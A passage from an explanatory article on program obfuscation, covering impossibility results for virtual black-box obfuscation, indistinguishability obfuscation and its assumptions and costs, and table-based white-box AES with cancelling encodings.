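The result also affects ciphers. If secure encryption schemes exist, some of them have a key that anyone can compute from any program that encrypts with it. The same holds for digital signatures. To build such a signature scheme, Barak and colleagues start with an ordinary one and add two things to every signature: the output of an unobfuscatable program on the message, and the signing key masked with a secret from that program. Someone who sees only signatures cannot unmask the key, but anyone with code that produces them can reconstruct the unobfuscatable program, read its secret and use it to unmask the key. Therefore, no general method can turn every secure cipher into code that is safe to publish. This does not show that AES is a cipher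 for which obfuscation must fail, since AES was not designed to contain an unobfuscatable program.

*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the negative result to quantum obfuscation of ordinary circuits. The result holds even though an obfuscated program in the form of a quantum state might survive only one use, which would interfere with an attack that has to run it repeatedly.

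### Password checks

The theorem rules out a single obfuscator that works for all programs. Obfuscators for a particular useful class of programs may still exist, and the theorem provides no attack on a program that lacks the special structure of *C* and *D*. Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals that their proof does not rule out, among them indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which requires only that obfuscations of two equal-sized programs computing the same function be hard to tell apart.

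Point functions are the best-known class for which VBB is possible, at least under strong assumptions. A point function returns 1 on one secret input *x* and 0 on all others, as a password check does. *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) gives a simple method that uses an idealised hash function *R*, which assigns a random value to every input. The obfuscated program stores *R*(*x*) instead of *x*, and when someone enters *y*, it checks whether *R*(*y*) equals the stored value.

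Real hash functions are not perfectly random, so *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) replaced *R* with a concrete construction. It uses a permutation *π*, a fixed public rule that rearranges all strings of *n* bits and is hard to reverse. The program stores 3*n* random strings and one check bit for each. The first check bit records whether *x* and the first random string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The second bit records the same for *π*(*x*) and the second string, the third for *π*(*π*(*x*)) and the third string, and so on. A given wrong password matches each check bit with probability 1/2, so it passes all of them with probability 1/2<sup>3*n*</sup>.

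The simulator in Wee's proof works because any given attacker can learn something from the check bits of only a few passwords. The simulator has a list of these passwords and tries each on the black box. If the black box accepts one, the simulator knows *x* and can compute the genuine check bits for the attacker. If it accepts none, the simulator gives the attacker random bits, and the attacker behaves almost exactly as it would with the genuine ones.

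This requires the unusually strong assumption that no circuit of polynomial size can reverse *π* on more than a polynomial number of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs. Wee shows that a similar assumption is necessary, but does not claim that this one is reasonable. An obfuscated password check is a circuit that outputs 1 on exactly one input. If an algorithm could decide, in a time of 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> multiplied by a polynomial in the circuit's size, whether an arbitrary circuit outputs 1 on any input, point-function obfuscation would be impossible. A comparably fast algorithm for the simpler problem 3-SAT would not obviously be enough, because the usual translation of a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate. Wee's definition is slightly weaker than the original because it allows the simulator to grow as the permitted error shrinks, but general obfuscation is still impossible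 under it.

Even a perfectly obfuscated password check does not protect a weak password. Anyone with black-box access to the check can find a four-digit PIN by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

Program *C* from the proof is a point function, except that it returns a longer message *b* instead of 1. Lynn and colleagues' method also covers this case. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* describes using an obfuscated function of this kind as a "digital locker", which stores a message under a password so that learning anything about the message is as hard as finding the password by trial and error. An obfuscator may therefore be able to hide *C* from an attacker who has only *C*, and the attack works only if the attacker also has *D*.

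### Functions with nothing to hide

Some functions meet the definition only because an attacker can learn them completely from their inputs and outputs, so obfuscation protects nothing. For example, the function `keyByte` from the section on code obfuscation adds 7 to a number and wraps the result around at 256. An attacker who knows that it adds a constant, but not which one, can submit 0 and learn from the output that the constant is 7.

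A VBB obfuscator for all functions of this type is easy to write. It runs the function on 0 to get the constant, then outputs the simplest program that adds it. This output satisfies the definition, because anyone with black-box access could have written the same program, but it shows the number 7 in plain view. The same trick works for every function that someone can learn exactly from queries, as Barak and colleagues note, so VBB gives such functions no protection.

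Wee proved a converse that shows why the limit to one-bit outputs matters. If the definition must cover attackers who can output anything, an obfuscator can handle exactly the functions that can be learned efficiently from queries. This rules out password checks and leaves only functions that have nothing to hide, because an attacker could reconstruct them from queries anyway.

### The charge of artificiality

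Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". Hardly any real program tests whether another program turns one secret number into another, so a company that wants to hide a cipher or a neural network could reasonably conclude that the theorem does not apply to its software.

In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai replied with *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, which gave impossibility results for much more ordinary functions. They changed the definition to give both the attacker and the simulator additional information, called auxiliary input. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him another, containing the same key, for messages about recruiting. Bob can study the two programs together, so a useful definition must cover what he can learn from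 both. An attacker studying the tutoring app's decryption routine also has auxiliary input, because the app comes with a model file encrypted under the key that the routine is supposed to hide.

The argument relies on the fact that nobody can compress data that looks random to them. Suppose an obfuscated cipher takes up 10,000 bytes, and consider its 16-byte outputs on 1,000 fixed inputs. The obfuscated program is a shorter description of these outputs than a table of them, which takes up 16,000 bytes. Someone with only black-box access can collect the table but cannot shrink it, because the outputs look random to them. Now suppose the auxiliary input is a program that hides a secret bit and reveals it only when given a program of at most 10,000 bytes that produces the right outputs. The attacker can submit the obfuscated cipher and get the bit, but the simulator has only black-box access,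 so it has no program short enough to submit.

The lock is also a program, and it has to keep its bit secret from people who read its code. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore obtained an either-or result. Either no obfuscator can protect locks of this general type, or none can protect any pseudorandom function, any secure encryption algorithm or any randomised signature algorithm against attackers with auxiliary input. (For encryption and signatures, this assumes that the algorithm generates its random numbers with a secret pseudorandom function.)

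They also proved an unconditional result for programs that compute such a function only for users who supply the solution to a puzzle, such as a service that signs a request only if it comes with the right proof of identity. The puzzles must come from an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. For these programs, VBB fails even if the auxiliary input is unrelated to the particular key inside the program. By contrast, any obfuscator that works for point functions, such as password checks, still works when the attacker has unrelated auxiliary input.

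In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) removed the either-or by showing that if iO is possible for all circuits, then VBB with auxiliary input is impossible for all the pseudorandom functions, encryption algorithms and signature algorithms above, even if the auxiliary input depends only on the publicly known design and not on the key. They also showed that the auxiliary input is less of an extra demand than it seems. The original definition requires a simulator for every attacker but no method of finding it. Requiring a single simulator that works for every attacker whose code it receives makes the definition equivalent to VBB with auxiliary input, so it fails for the same functions.

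These results only partly answer the objection. The functions are now natural, but the proofs use an auxiliary input constructed for the purpose, which no company would ship with its app. If iO exists, a designer cannot get a guarantee for a typical cipher that holds regardless of what else the attacker has. The encrypted model file on the student's phone is a much more ordinary auxiliary input, and none of these proofs shows how to use it to extract the key.

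## Indistinguishability obfuscation: what it hides and what it costs

After proving that VBB is impossible in general, Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a weaker goal. Cryptographers have since found ways to build iO for every circuit from assumptions they consider well founded. But it is harder to say what iO hides than what VBB would hide, and the constructions with the best proofs are far too slow to run.

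### Two programs that look alike

An indistinguishability obfuscator must run in polynomial time, and the obfuscated circuit iO(*C*) must give the same output as *C* on every input. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, state the secrecy condition for any two circuits *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> that have the same size and agree on every input. For every efficient attacker *A*,

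|Pr[*A*(iO(*C*<sub>0</sub>)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(iO(*C*<sub>1</sub>)) = 1]| ≤ *α*(*λ*)

Here *λ* is the security parameter, a number that the designer increases to make attacks harder, and *α* is negligible as before. Unlike the definition of VBB, this one uses no simulator or black box.

The function `keyByte`, which adds 7 and wraps the result around at 256, can be written in two ways:

```
C0:  k = b + 7;     if k > 255:  k = k - 256
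C1:  k = b - 249;   if k < 0:    k = k + 256
```

Both programs turn 10 into 17 and 250 into 1. Under iO, someone who knows both originals and receives an obfuscated copy of one can do almost no better than guess which one it was. Like VBB, iO does not protect the number 7. An obfuscator that output *C*<sub>0</sub> itself for both programs would satisfy the definition of iO for this pair.

The guarantee is more useful for information that does not affect the output. Suppose a programmer has left an old password in a branch that never runs. Replacing the password with zeros gives a program of the same size that computes the same function. The two obfuscated versions are indistinguishable, so the obfuscated program reveals nothing about the password. A cipher's key does affect the output, so two AES programs with different keys compute different functions and the guarantee does not apply to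 them.

### The best any obfuscator could do

A more encouraging result came in 2007, when Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to best-possible obfuscation, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. The obfuscated program then reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function.

To see why, let *P* be a company's program, and let *Q* be the program of the same size that does the same job and is hardest to understand. Whatever an attacker can learn from iO(*P*), they can also learn from iO(*Q*), because they cannot tell the two apart. And anyone who has *Q* can produce iO(*Q*) by running the obfuscator. So iO(*P*) reveals nothing that an attacker could not work out from *Q*. The company gets this protection without finding *Q* or knowing that it exists. The argument requires an efficient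 obfuscator, since otherwise the person with *Q* could not run it.

Conversely, best-possible obfuscation implies indistinguishability obfuscation. Best-possible obfuscation means that a simulator given any equivalent program of the right size can imitate the obfuscated program. Given *C*<sub>1</sub>, the simulator can imitate the obfuscated versions of both *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub>, so those two versions must look alike.

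iO is guaranteed to hide a secret only if some equivalent program of similar size hides it. No program can hide the 7 in `keyByte`. For a password check, Wee's construction hides the password under a strong assumption, so iO would also hide it in a plain comparison if the company first padded the comparison with idle instructions to the length of Wee's program. Jain, Jin and colleagues, in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (2025), note that many applications of iO need such padding for their security proofs.

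Nobody has proved that any AES program hides its key. If a secure white-box implementation exists, iO applied to ordinary AES code with enough padding would be at least as good, but nobody knows how much padding that would take. In *5Gen-C*, Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova (2017) assumed that their iO schemes achieve VBB for the keyed functions they obfuscate, and knew of no attack that showed otherwise.

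### The first construction

In 2013, Garg and colleagues published the first candidate indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) for all circuits. *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, by Apon, Huang and colleagues, explains the method with a single AND gate, which returns 1 only if both input bits are 1.

The obfuscator first represents the program as a path through four points: start, halfway, accept and reject. If the first bit is 1, the path goes from start to halfway, and if the second bit is also 1, it goes on to accept. A 0 at either step leads to reject. The obfuscator then writes two matrices for each bit, one for the step taken if the bit is 0 and one for the step taken if it is 1. To run the program, the user picks the matrix for each bit's value and multiplies the chosen matrices. One entry of the product is 1 if the path reached accept and 0 otherwise.

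Next, the obfuscator disguises each pair of neighbouring matrices by multiplying one by a random matrix and the other by its inverse, which cancel out in the product. With ordinary numbers, 3 and 4 might become 3 × 5 = 15 and 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, whose product is still 12. Disguising the matrices stops an attacker from multiplying them in the wrong order.

But a longer program reads the same input bit several times, so an attacker could treat that bit as 0 at one step and 1 at another. This would produce an output that the real program never gives, which might reveal something about how the program works. The obfuscator therefore encodes every matrix entry with a multilinear map, also known as a graded encoding scheme. Anyone can add and multiply the encoded numbers in permitted combinations and test whether the final result is zero, but they should not be able to read the numbers. Carmer and colleagues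 compare this to fully homomorphic encryption with a "broken" decryption procedure that anyone can use to test for zero.

The multilinear maps were the weak point. Attackers found that a successful zero test could reveal more than that the result was zero. Jain, Lin and Sahai wrote in 2020 that every earlier iO construction had needed a new assumption made up for the purpose, and that cryptanalysts had broken several of them. The attacks did not work on every obfuscated function. In 2017, Carmer and colleagues knew of none that broke obfuscated pseudorandom functions, the class that most resembles a cipher with a hidden key.

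### Four older assumptions

Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes:

- Learning with errors (LWE) concerns linear equations with small errors. For example, let the secret be (3, 5) and let all arithmetic wrap around at 17. The coefficients (2, 4) give 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, which wraps to 9, and an error of 1 turns this into 10. The attacker sees many sets of coefficients with their slightly wrong results. The assumption is that they cannot distinguish these results from random numbers.
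- Learning parity with noise (LPN), in the version used here, has equations of the same kind, but most are exactly right and a few have completely random results. The share of random results is 1/*ℓ*<sup>*δ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is the number of secret values and *δ* lies between 0 and 1. With 10,000 secret values and *δ* = 1/2, about one equation in a hundred is wrong.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches *n* random bits into *n*<sup>1+*τ*</sup> bits that look random, for some *τ* above 0, and each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. With *τ* = 1/2, it would turn 10,000 bits into a million.
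- The SXDH assumption concerns pairs of groups, usually built from elliptic curves, with a "pairing" that combines an element of each. In either group, an attacker who sees *g*<sup>*x*</sup> and *g*<sup>*y*</sup> should be unable to distinguish *g*<sup>*xy*</sup> from a random element.

The 2026 journal version of *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* replaces SXDH with DLIN, a related assumption about groups with a symmetric pairing.

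Earlier work had reduced the problem to one missing component, a pseudorandom generator whose output could be computed by a formula that never multiplies more than two private numbers together. Jain, Lin and Sahai built it by hiding the seed of the simple generator inside LPN equations. Few of these equations contain errors, and each output bit depends on only a few seed bits, so the errors corrupt a small share of the output bits. A short precomputed correction fixes those bits.

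The theorem requires all four problems to be subexponentially hard, meaning that for some constant *c* above 0, no attacker succeeds in time 2<sup>*λ*<sup>*c*</sup></sup>, except with a tiny probability. It needs this because iO's guarantee covers pairs of programs that agree on every input. As Jain, Jin and colleagues put it informally, the security proof has to run long enough to decide whether the two programs are equivalent. With *n* input bits, this can take about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, so the designer needs *λ*<sup>*c*</sup> to be larger than *n*. For a program with 100 input bits, *λ* must exceed about 167 if *c* is 0.9, but 10,000 if *c* is 0.5. If a better attack lowers *c*, the obfuscated program must be larger and slower, but the theorem fails only if no positive *c* works.

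### How the 2026 results affect the assumptions

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic also found a refutation. The hypothesis was that for some *ε* above 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with *n* variables in time 2<sup>*εn*</sup>. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new algorithms' running time as 2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)</sup>.

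This is a 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> algorithm, which means that its exponent grows more slowly than *n*, but only slightly. Ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent for *n* = 2<sup>100</sup> is about 0.66*n*. An exponent of *n*<sup>0.9</sup> would be about 0.001*n*. Brunner and colleagues therefore propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. It rules out only algorithms whose exponent is the input length raised to a power below 1.

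Refuting ETH can lead to faster attacks on the four assumptions behind iO, even though ETH is not one of them, because attackers can translate other problems into the form that the new algorithms solve. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum published a classical subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves at the end of October. Anyone who can compute such logarithms can recognise *g*<sup>*xy*</sup> and break SXDH. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote from Smart's prompts, derives a slightly subexponential attack on some forms of LWE. It assumes the theorem behind the new algorithms and explicitly does not claim a practical attack.

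The iO theorem needs only some positive *c*, so a subexponential attack does not by itself contradict its assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai already noted in 2020 that the best known attacks on LPN took subexponential time at their settings.

Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, distinguishes two assumptions about LWE with *n* secret values. The first is that no algorithm breaks it in time 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup>. The second rules out only time 2<sup>*O*(*n*<sup>*β*</sup>)</sup> for a fixed *β* between 1/2 and 1, so it is weaker and could hold even if the first failed. In September 2026, before the ETH refutation, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave a classical algorithm that takes time 2<sup>Θ(*n*/ln ln *n*)</sup> when the errors are very small or the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic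 wraps around) is large enough. In those settings, the algorithm breaks the first assumption but not the second. The iO theorem needs only the weaker kind of hardness, and even a *c* below 1/2 would be enough.

Anthropic's quantum algorithm for lattices, published on 30 November 2026, is a much larger improvement but applies to a different problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and solving LWE means finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Many practical systems use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make them more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as *n*<sup>*O*(log *n*)</sup> for certain structured lattices, where *n*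 is the size of each structured component and the number of components, called the rank, is fixed.

Such a running time eventually falls below 2<sup>*n*<sup>*c*</sup></sup> for every positive *c*. For example, if *n* is 2<sup>20</sup>, then *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> is 2<sup>400</sup>, while 2<sup>√*n*</sup> is 2<sup>1024</sup>. The lattice problems the algorithm solves are therefore not subexponentially hard for quantum computers. However, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that the running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial of the rank. CIRG estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations for even the smallest settings of the current encryption standards.

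The result does not affect the LWE assumption that Jain, Lin and Sahai use, because their coefficients are uniformly random and have no such structure. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) likewise described generic LWE as apparently still unbroken.

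A large quantum computer would break the Jain, Lin and Sahai construction anyway, since Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms efficiently. The new algorithm matters more for designers who want iO secure against quantum computers and might use structured lattices to make it faster.

### What has run so far

In 2014, Apon and colleagues presented the first implementation of the type of obfuscator that Garg and colleagues had proposed. The most complex function they could obfuscate was a check for a 16-bit password. There are only 65,536 such passwords, so an attacker could try them all without studying the code.

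The main obstacle was the size of the obfuscated program. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, a 2014 analysis found that early constructions turned a formula of size *s* into an obfuscated program of size proportional to *s*<sup>10.92</sup>, and reduced this to *s*<sup>5</sup>. Even then, doubling the size of the formula makes the obfuscated program 32 times larger.

By 2017, Carmer and colleagues could obfuscate a pseudorandom function with 62,000 gates and a 64-bit key. Obfuscation took just under four hours, and each evaluation took about an hour. The function had 12 input bits and 12 output bits, so a table of all 4,096 answers would fit in about 6 kilobytes. Anyone with the obfuscated program could compile that table in about 171 days and then use it in place of the program.

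### Speed against confidence

*Obfuscation* (Buterin, 2026), a survey by Ethereum's co-founder, divides the surviving approaches into three families, which trade efficiency against "bravery on security assumptions". The most rigorous family has running times above *λ*<sup>10</sup>. For a typical *λ* of 100, *λ*<sup>10</sup> is 10<sup>20</sup> steps, or about three years on a machine that performs a trillion steps per second. Much of the running time comes from nesting several kinds of encryption and repeating the work for every input bit. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography* quotes him saying that conservative settings lead to expected running times "longer than the lifetime of the universe", and names Diamond iO and local mixing as the two leading candidates for a faster method.

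Diamond iO, a construction by Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025, last revised in June 2026), uses lattices. Like the rigorous constructions, it relies on functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder compute one particular function of an encrypted input and learn nothing else about that input. Earlier methods turned functional encryption into iO by running its encryption algorithm again for every input bit. Diamond iO uses simple matrix products instead, which Suegami and colleagues estimate makes the conversion at least 2<sup>118</sup> times faster.

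The functional encryption itself is still extremely slow. By the same estimates, the conversion step takes less than 10<sup>−31</sup> per cent of the total evaluation time. If that step took a nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 30 million billion years. The roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO*, the project behind Diamond iO, set a 2026 target of obfuscating a program with at least 64 input bits, and listed the project as 10 per cent complete.

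Besides LWE, Diamond iO relies on two newer assumptions, "private-coin evasive LWE" and "all-product LWE", the second of which Suegami and colleagues introduced themselves. For general circuits, the proof also uses an idealised model of a pseudorandom function. Jain, Jin and colleagues point out that there are attacks on evasive LWE, although they knew of none on the encryption scheme they were discussing, which also relied on it.

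Local mixing uses no algebraic structure. In *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose making many small random changes to a circuit, none of which changes what it computes. This approach resembles commercial obfuscation more than the other two families do. One implementation came with a $10,000 bounty for finding a smaller program that did the same job, and *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* describes how its author solved the challenge.

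Buterin is hopeful that researchers and AI systems will remove the bottlenecks one by one, until obfuscation takes perhaps a day on a powerful graphics processor. Witness encryption, a related field, has recently made progress of this kind. It locks a message so that anyone who can solve a given puzzle can read it. It can be built from iO, but the general constructions with proofs in well-studied models were far from practical. In *Praxis*, Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026) built a direct scheme that encrypts a message in seconds on a laptop. Its ciphertext is 7.88 gibibytes, more than ten orders of magnitude smaller than an earlier scheme would need for the same puzzle and security level. The scheme cannot replace iO for the tutoring company because it hides a message rather than a program.

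### One pass through a small network

The size of an obfuscated program is now less of a problem in theory. Jain, Jin and colleagues showed in 2025 that for a large class of useful programs, the obfuscated version can be less than twice as large as the original. They also separate a program's public part from its secret part, so that the obfuscated code grows only with the secret part. If the tutoring company shipped an adapter for a public base model, the base model would not add to the size. However, these results start from existing iO constructions and apply to the program's length, not its running time. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026) study how much overhead is unavoidable in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*.

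A small neural network that recognises handwritten digits would have more than three times as many gates as the function that Carmer and colleagues obfuscated in the 2017 benchmark, even if each multiplication and addition counted as a single gate. For an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, a network with one layer of 128 neurons followed by 10 outputs needs 784 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 101,632 multiplications per pass and about as many additions, which would make about 203,000 gates.

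A circuit that works on individual bits is much larger. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes roughly 400 logic gates, so the network would need about 41 million, or 650 times as many as the 2017 function. If the evaluation time grew in proportion, recognising one digit would take 650 hours, or 27 days. The actual time would probably be much longer, because it also depends on how many multiplications must be done in sequence. The image also has 784 × 8 = 6,272 input bits instead of 12.

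The tutoring model has 0.6 billion weights and performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each piece of text it produces. By the same arithmetic, each piece would require 240 billion gates and take about 440 years. The company could instead obfuscate only the routine that decrypts the model file, but in 2017 Carmer and colleagues were "still far from obfuscating the complete AES algorithm".

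## White-box cryptography: hiding a key in lookup tables

Because iO is still too slow to protect a cipher, companies that ship cipher keys in software use white-box cryptography, which protects code that runs one known cipher with one fixed key. The protected code is called a white-box implementation.

### Televisions, players and phones

The technique began with pay television and digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what customers can do with the films, music and books they buy. A broadcaster encrypts a channel, and software in the customer's set-top box decrypts it. The customer may be the attacker, because a customer who extracts the key and publishes it lets other people watch for free.

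Chow and colleagues, who published the first white-box implementation of AES in 2002, did not aim to keep the key secret permanently. They compared their method to smart cards, which attackers regularly break but many businesses still find worthwhile. They also accepted slow code, because many systems use the protected routine only to decrypt other keys and do most of the work in ordinary code. Their companion paper, *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, covered the older cipher DES.

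A payment app on a phone stores encrypted transaction credentials and decrypts one for each purchase. The attacker is usually malware rather than the phone's owner, who has no reason to steal from themselves. *Security Reductions for White-Box Key-Storage in Mobile Payments* (Bock, Brzuska and colleagues, 2019) reports that payment apps certified by Mastercard use white-box implementations. Many phones have secure hardware for keys, but it may not support the required cipher. *White-box Cryptography with Device Binding from Token-based Obfuscation and more* (Agrawal, Alpírez Bock and colleagues) gives the example of 3DES, an older cipher that payment systems rely on heavily but that Android's key store has supported only since version 9.

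### One round of AES as tables

AES with a 128-bit key processes 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. It expands the key into eleven round keys of 16 bytes each, the first of which is the key itself. A round has four steps:

- Key addition combines each byte with a byte of the round key by xor.
- Substitution replaces each byte with another, using a fixed public table called the S-box.
- The row shift moves the bytes to new positions.
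- Column mixing replaces each group of four bytes with four combinations of them. The last round skips this step and adds the eleventh round key instead.

Chow and colleagues turned every AES step except the row shift into table lookups, so that the round keys would not appear in memory during key addition. *A Tutorial on White-box AES* (Muir, 2013) reconstructs their design in detail.

The design merges key addition with substitution. If *k* is a byte of the round key and *S* is the S-box, one table stores *T*(*x*) = *S*(*x* xor *k*) for all 256 values of *x*. Ten rounds of 16 bytes need 160 such tables. The key byte no longer appears in the code, but the tables alone don't hide it, because an attacker can look up *T*(0), which equals *S*(*k*), and use the public S-box to find *k*.

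Column mixing takes four bytes at once, so a single table for it would need 2<sup>32</sup> entries of four bytes, or 17 gigabytes. But the step is linear, so a program can look up each byte's contribution in its own 1,024-byte table and combine the four contributions by xor. The design merges the key tables into these four and also uses small tables for the xor operations, because the values being combined will be disguised.

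### Encodings that cancel

The disguise is an encoding, a random relabelling of values that the next table reverses. Suppose the output of table *T* goes into table *R*. The company picks a random encoding *g* and ships tables *T′* and *R′* instead. *T′* maps *x* to *g*(*T*(*x*)), and *R′* undoes *g* and then applies *R*. Using *T′* and then *R′* gives the same answer as *T* and then *R*, but the unencoded value *T*(*x*) never appears in memory.

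A tiny example cipher works on two-bit values, from 0 to 3, and its key is 2. Its public S-box turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 3, 0 and 2. The next step, also public, subtracts the value from 3. The encoding *g* turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 0, 1 and 2.

| Input *x* | *x* xor 2 | True value *T*(*x*) | Encoded value *T′*(*x*) | Result after *R′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
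| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker sees that *T′* turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 1, 0 and 2. The key could be 2 with the encoding above, or 0 with an encoding that swaps 1 and 3. Each of the four possible keys fits the table with exactly one encoding, so *T′* alone reveals nothing about the key.

The two tables together reveal the key. *R′* maps 3 to 3, and only 0 gives 3 when subtracted from 3, so the label 3 must stand for the true value 0. Since *T′*(0) is 3, the true value *T*(0) is 0. The S-box produces 0 only from 2, so the key is 2. To prevent this, the designer has to encode the output of *R′* as well, and that of every later table in the cipher.

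In the AES design, tables inside the cipher have encodings on their inputs and outputs. Each encoding covers four bits, for which there are 16!, or about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, possible relabellings. Larger encodings would make the xor tables too big. A table that combines two four-bit values takes 128 bytes, while one for two eight-bit values would take 65,536. Muir explains that someone who studies only one encoded key table, like *T′*, learns nothing about its key byte. This property, called local security, does not protect against attackers who compare several tables, as those in the next section do.

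Four-bit encodings also reveal patterns in the S-box, because relabelling values does not change how often they repeat. The S-box's rows and columns have distinctive counts of repeated half-bytes, and Chow and colleagues showed that an attacker could use these counts to recover the output encodings. So they added random linear transformations, called mixing bijections, which make each output bit depend on several input bits. Removing these transformations requires an extra set of tables in each of the first nine rounds.

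| Purpose of the tables | Number | Size of each | Lookups per 16-byte block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, substitution and mixing | 288 | 1,024 bytes | 288 |
| Xor within the rounds | 1,728 | 128 bytes | 1,728 |
| Disguising the cipher's input and output | 32 | 4,096 bytes | 128 |
| Xor for that disguise | 960 | 128 bytes | 960 |
| Total | 3,008 | 770,048 bytes together | 3,104 |

A conventional table-based AES needs 4,352 bytes of tables and about 300 operations. Decrypting the tutoring company's 600-megabyte model with the white-box version would take about 116 billion lookups, which would take two minutes at a billion lookups per second. A single table mapping every possible input to its output would give an attacker only black-box access, but it would take up 5.4 × 10<sup>39</sup> bytes.

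Chow and colleagues had no proof that their smaller tables were secure. They estimated how many combinations of encodings could produce the same table. By this measure the xor tables were the weakest, with about 2<sup>48</sup> combinations, which a computer of the time could have tried in about three days. They did not know how an attacker would recognise the right combination, and they argued that the protection only had to last for a limited period.

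### Encoding the input and output

The chain of encodings is open at both ends, where the cipher takes input and produces output. If the input and output are both ordinary AES data, the attacker has a fixed starting point. Muir reports that Chow and colleagues could narrow the key search from 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities to 2<sup>32</sup> for a version without encodings at the ends.

They therefore recommended external encodings. If *D<sub>k</sub>* is AES decryption with the key *k*, the white-box program computes *G* ∘ *D<sub>k</sub>* ∘ *F*<sup>−1</sup>, where *F* and *G* are secret encodings of whole 16-byte blocks. The program removes *F*, decrypts, and then applies *G*. In a pay-television system, the broadcaster's server would apply *F* to the encrypted film before sending it. The player would remove *G* just before showing the picture, so a thief who copied only the decryption tables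 would get scrambled output.

The program then no longer computes AES. Whoever encrypts data for it must also apply *F*, and whoever uses its output must know how to remove *G*. A broadcaster can arrange this if it controls both the server and the player, but a payment app that receives standard AES data from a bank's server would need the bank to change its system. The app could apply *F* itself, but then *F* would be on the phone, where an attacker could study it.

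The tutoring company encrypts its own model, so it could apply *F* on its server. But the app would have to remove *G* before computing with the weights, which would expose them as before.

### Four ways to fail

For years, researchers judged white-box implementations mainly by whether attackers could extract the key. *White-Box Security Notions for Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Delerablée, Lepoint and colleagues, 2013) defined resistance to key extraction and three other security goals as games between a challenger and an attacker. A white-box compiler takes a key *k* and a random number *r* and produces a program that encrypts or decrypts with *k*. The compiler meets a goal if no attacker who runs for at most time *τ* wins the game with probability above *ε*, where the designer chooses both limits. In stronger versions of the games, the attacker can also request decryptions of chosen messages,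 or more programs compiled with the same key, as if several customers pooled their copies.

In the key-extraction game, the attacker receives a program containing a random key and wins by recovering the key. For example, a customer wins by working out the 16-byte AES key from the tables in a television player. Resistance to this attack is the weakest of the four goals, because someone who has the key can also defeat the other three. In 2013, Delerablée and colleagues did not know how to achieve even this goal for AES.

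One-wayness means that a program for encrypting does not help anyone decrypt. The attacker receives the program and the encryption of a random message, and wins by finding the message. If the tutoring app encrypts students' essays before sending them to a teacher, a student who takes the app apart should not be able to read a classmate's essay. A one-way program therefore works as public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt.

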